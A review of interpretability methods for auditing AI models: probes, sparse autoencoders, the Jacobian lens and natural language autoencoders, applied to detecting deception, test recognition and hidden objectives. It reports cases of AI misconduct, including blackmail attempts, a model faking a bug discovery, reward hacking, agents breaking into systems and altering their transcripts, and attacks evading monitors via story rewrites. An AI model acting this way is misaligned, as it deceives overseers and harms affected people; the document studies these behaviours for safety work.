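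Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" was much simpler and worked just as well on these eight models. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. Access to the activations therefore added little in this test, although the probes caught more sabotage by agents than this method did.

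The eighth model shows how a probe can miss a goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. With a free-tier user, where the model behaves normally, it caught only 2% of the model's denials that it had this goal, so it would rarely alert an auditor who tested the model only as a free-tier user. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free-tier users.

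Linear probes scored within 0.05 of the more complex designs on most of the larger models, so much of the success seems to come from the training data. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probe scored 0.89, while both of the more complex designs that read many tokens scored 0.98.

### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

Limiting a probe to a few interpretable features might keep it from relying on surface correlates. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to help in this way. A plain probe can combine thousands of numbers and pick up many irrelevant patterns, while one limited to a few learned features might find only the important concepts.

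The researchers tested this on harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. To test on unfamiliar material, they used other datasets, along with certain jailbreaks and transformations they had kept out of the training data.

The plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on that test. A probe on the best single feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts, so some of the relevant information was missing from the autoencoder altogether.

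The features did help the researchers clean their data, since a question-mark feature had led them to notice the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Cleaning the data also improved the plain probe. They note that Kantamneni and colleagues also found simpler ways to discover such flaws, and that Apollo Research likewise found plain probes better than autoencoder probes at detecting deception.

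After this project, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It planned to spend more time comparing versions of a model, studying models trained to deceive and interpreting models that reason before they answer. In a discussion of the post, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said the decision rested on several failed applications and known defects such as absorption, not just this experiment. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later reported further evidence of defects in the features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in artificial data.

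Sam Marks, whose earlier work on feature circuits used sparse autoencoders, disagreed about what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not improve a probe, because a rule that uses few concepts won't necessarily transfer better. He would prefer a test in which people examine the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. He also argued that using a linear probe only as a classifier is not really interpretability, since nobody learns anything from its direction. On this evidence, the plain probe is still the better choice for someone who needs a way to detect the property and has labelled examples.

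### Probes in deployed systems

Google has put probes into the user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which experts can label more easily than deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations, whereas having a second, comparable model read everything could double the computation.

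Their main difficulty was long prompts, which can contain over 900,000 tokens of code. Suppose each token of a 1,000-token attack scores 5 and each of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code scores −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code alone. The researchers therefore chose a probe that computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here would be 5. The table compares this probe with other classifiers.

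| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks rewritten as narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Probe with learned attention | 0.3% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Chosen probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

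The chosen probe handled long prompts even though its training data contained none, but it missed over 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. The researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

They also used the probe as a first filter to classify clear cases and pass uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues note that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic also found probes a promising and cheap way to detect misuse.

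*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that the use of probes is still limited because legitimate defensive work can look much like an attack, and because checking every token is practical only if the probe is built into the software that runs the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that a monitor can go out of date when developers update the model, and that even a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can make results worse once a system acts on its warnings.

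### When most alarms are false

Even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms when the behavior it detects is rare. Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe flags 95 of the deceptive responses and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

In general, if π is the share of responses that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

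r · π / (r · π + f · (1 − π))

Raising recall to 100% would add only five true alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 honest responses. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their threshold.

The 1% rate also holds only if live traffic resembles the text used to set the threshold. If 5% of the million responses were harmless role-play of a kind missing from that text, and the probe flagged 90% of them, they alone would produce 45,000 false alarms.

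One such alarm is therefore not enough evidence for a developer to block a user or conclude that a model is deceptive. The probe is still useful for deciding what to examine, since it reduces a million responses to about 10,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 that matter. If a second monitor also had 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 90 true cases and 100 false ones would remain for people to read. In practice, sarcasm or fiction might mislead both monitors, so more false cases would probably remain.

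An alarm from the same probe is much more likely to be real where deception is common. If half the responses were deceptive, 99% of the probe's alarms would be real. An auditor who already has reason to suspect a model can therefore give an alarm more weight than someone who monitors everyday traffic. A developer who trains the model to stop setting off the probe may lose that evidence, because a probe can stop detecting deception reliably once it is used as a training target.

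## Reading what a model represents but does not say

A probe can only find the property it was trained to find. Researchers could partly make up for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, since they may notice problems nobody had thought to look for. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

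Anthropic published two methods in 2026 that turn activations into words and need no labelled examples. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation tends to make a model output, either next or later in the text. A natural language autoencoder generates a few short paragraphs about the activation.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which takes the residual stream h at a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last layer:

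softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here W_U is the model's final matrix, and norm is the rescaling step before it. Researchers read the few tokens with the highest scores. This works well in late layers, but in earlier layers the model may store the same concept along a different direction, which makes the top tokens hard to interpret.

To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ affects the last layer. They considered the effect at the same position t and at every later position t′, and averaged it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

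J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

J_ℓ is a single matrix for each layer. If it left every vector unchanged, the second formula would be the logit lens.

Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, and W_U takes the score for "spider" from the second. A middle layer stores the concept in the first number, so the stream there is (1, 0) and the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If later layers usually add the first number to the second, J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). If we leave out the rescaling, W_U then gives "spider" a score of 1.

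Averaging over a thousand varied prompts separates what an activation tends to make the model say from its effects in particular prompts, which should mostly cancel out. For example, a representation of "spider" raises the score of "8" when the question is how many legs an animal has. A related method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps before it.

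The Jacobian lens often shows intermediate steps that a model does not write down. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing the intermediate results, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 a few layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U · J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. About 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so the lens leaves out most of what the model computes.

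### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses the concepts in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model. They measured how much of each of two word directions an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged.

The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" appears in the lens, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, and the answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

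Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, typically by about 17% of the range. This suggests that the swap did not work only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". If that were the reason, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each representation into the part that the word directions could reconstruct and the part they could not, then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

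| What the researchers swapped | Share of trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's word directions held at their original values | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the concept's variation but for most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. This result is useful evidence against the kind of artificial route Makelov and colleagues warned of, because the experiment traces the effect through the model instead of only checking the final answer.

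Some concepts are harder to swap. In a broader test, the researchers made swaps such as replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language or continent. Of 192 swaps, 76 put the expected answer first, and doubling the swaps' strength raised the number to 101. Failures were concentrated among concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap, such as small numbers.

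### When the lens and the behaviour come apart

Anyone using the lens as a monitor also needs to know whether the words it lists affect the model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens as often as it had for the author question.

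A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. To continue a text with lines of equal length, a model must keep some track of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this, and swapping numbers did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer.

To see which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The most extensive ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that require an intermediate step, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

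The lens is therefore best suited to problems the model has to work through silently. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as the line lengths did, so a list without suspicious words is weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

### Recognising a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, even if it never mentions the test. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of this in a well-known scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day.

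As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, it showed "threat" and "survival". The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The researchers then ablated the directions for these two words and for related ones such as "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

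| | Ordinary model | Directions ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The difference between thirteen blackmail attempts and none is unlikely to be chance, although the runs come from only six prompts. The ablation shows that these directions help to prevent blackmail in this scenario. It is less certain that they do so only by representing a test, because words like "fake" and "false" may also help the model judge whether a claim in an email is true. In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, and a test score alone would not have revealed that the model behaved worse in 7% of runs without that recognition.

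The lens also gave clues in pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. These are selected cases, and the transcript shows the misconduct anyway, so they mainly suggest that the lens can give an earlier warning.

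A harder test is to detect a bad tendency on prompts where the model behaves normally. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained a model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on such tasks. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary programming requests, such as one for a function that checks credit card numbers, and started its reply with the word "I". At that word, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent in the lens, while an ordinary model showed essentially none of them.

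These words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect what the documents were about, and it would be premature to treat them as evidence of an intention to deceive. The lens showed no such words on requests unrelated to programming.

### Limits of the lens and of the workspace comparison

The lens has directions only for single-token concepts, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer words and phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. In the last few layers, they mainly show the next word. A word can also appear just because it is in the prompt. Mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it.

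Some of the noise comes from the averaging. The original method weights all positions equally, including some with very noisy gradients (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each and learns how to combine them, mostly by discarding the clusters that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably.

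Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, which in neuroscientific theory is a place with limited room where many specialised brain processes share information. The J-space has some similar properties. After a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the lens at once. MLP layers amplify word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which would help many parts of the model use them.

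Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge clear gaps in the comparison. A transformer has no obviously separate processors that compete for the workspace, and information passes through its layers once instead of circulating as it does in the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, found several close similarities to the human workspace. They discussed the work with Lindsey while it was under way, and Anthropic revised the report partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not entirely independent.

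An outside review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, argues that the lens finds something important in models whether or not it resembles a workspace. The theory did seem to yield useful predictions, but the reviewer cautions that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are known. The comparison matters little for auditing models, because the results of the swaps and ablations don't depend on it.

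### Translating an activation into text and back

A list of single words cannot easily express a thought such as "the user is probably not a native speaker". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write such descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

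- **The verbaliser** receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z.
- **The reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

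The researchers report the share of variation explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in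 the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned the other four.

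This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is the audit's best-confirmed finding, because the researchers got the hypothesis from the NLA but could check it without using the NLA.

In another case, a code tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, as features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model called the tool. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned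 to deceive.

Researchers can also use an NLA to change a model's behaviour. They edit a description, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's own activation. For the rhyme about the carrot and the rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description. The new rhymes appeared about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

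A second edit is more convincing because it did not name the new answer. A prompt asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. But the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

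They also used NLAs to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the NLA describe the activations, and counted the response if a grading model found recognition of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, the rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it was being tested. According to the website Noqta, the rate was about 16% on tests of destructive coding and 26% on a coding benchmark, but under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

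A response is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of responses. The researchers checked 50 real programming sessions and found two flagged, both conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks a situation is a test, so the researchers checked their measure by changing things that should affect it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although some differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from representing a test moved the rate in the expected direction. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. On the blackmail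 scenario, the measure gave a lower rate than reading what the model wrote, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from a long response.

### Checking for invented detail

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean history, one named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. Three patterns emerged:

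- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations or other details.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true.
- Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to judge a single claim.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so longer training may not solve the problem. The researchers read descriptions for repeated themes and confirm anything important with another method.

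These checks only cover statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors are more interested in statements such as "the model suspects a trick", but there is nothing to compare these with. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. Still, a description may be more trustworthy than the answer to a leading question, because nobody has suggested to the verbaliser what to find.

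Describing every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is also impractical, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model with a secret objective and tested whether teams of auditors could discover it. The model was first trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit such biases and conceal that it did so. Some teams could examine the model's internals, while others could only talk to it.

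Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. Bricken and colleagues gave an agent features from a sparse autoencoder. The agent could succeed only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. The features might therefore have mainly helped it search those documents, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model may not have.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned 47 of 52 invented biases. An agent succeeded if it found that the model represented its behavior as exploiting errors in reward models, and noticing an individual bias, such as the one involving chocolate, was not enough. Neither the NLA nor the sparse autoencoder was trained on the documents.

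According to Noqta, agents with an NLA identified the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Some succeeded using only the NLA and conversations with the model. In a typical case, the agent asked for a recipe, and the NLA described the added chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

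These figures are still low, and the NLA had the advantage of starting as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. An auditor could also start from a copy of a real model, but only with access to its weights. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned only individual biases. The simplest method, searching the training data, worked very well where it was possible. Agents who could search only the early training data found the invented documents almost at once.

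Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model from the same exercise. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for questions like 17 times 23, but never for a comparison model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. But the researchers knew which words to count, and these words were mixed in with many ordinary ones such as "chat" and "bot". An auditor who didn't know the objective might not have noticed them.

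### Investigating real incidents

These tools could in principle help explain why a model did something harmful outside a planned experiment, but the largest such investigation of 2026 did not use them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in.

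In his personal blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that the investigators' evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's contains the word "activation" or "interpretability".

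The investigators also had no access to the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI told them was unavailable even to its own researchers. Anyone who still has a model's weights and an accurate saved transcript can usually recompute the model's activations by running it on the transcript.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. To look for more, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as serious. A method that writes hundreds of tokens about each activation could not search on this scale, so it is more useful for studying a case after a search that uses less compute has found it.

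Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test. This is hard to settle from transcripts alone, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. One could ablate the directions for "fake" and "simulation" in the newer models, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail scenario, and see whether the unauthorised actions return.

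Lindsey names both assessments as examples of investigations that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in. In December 2026 he announced that the team had shifted its priorities. It had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, especially monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).
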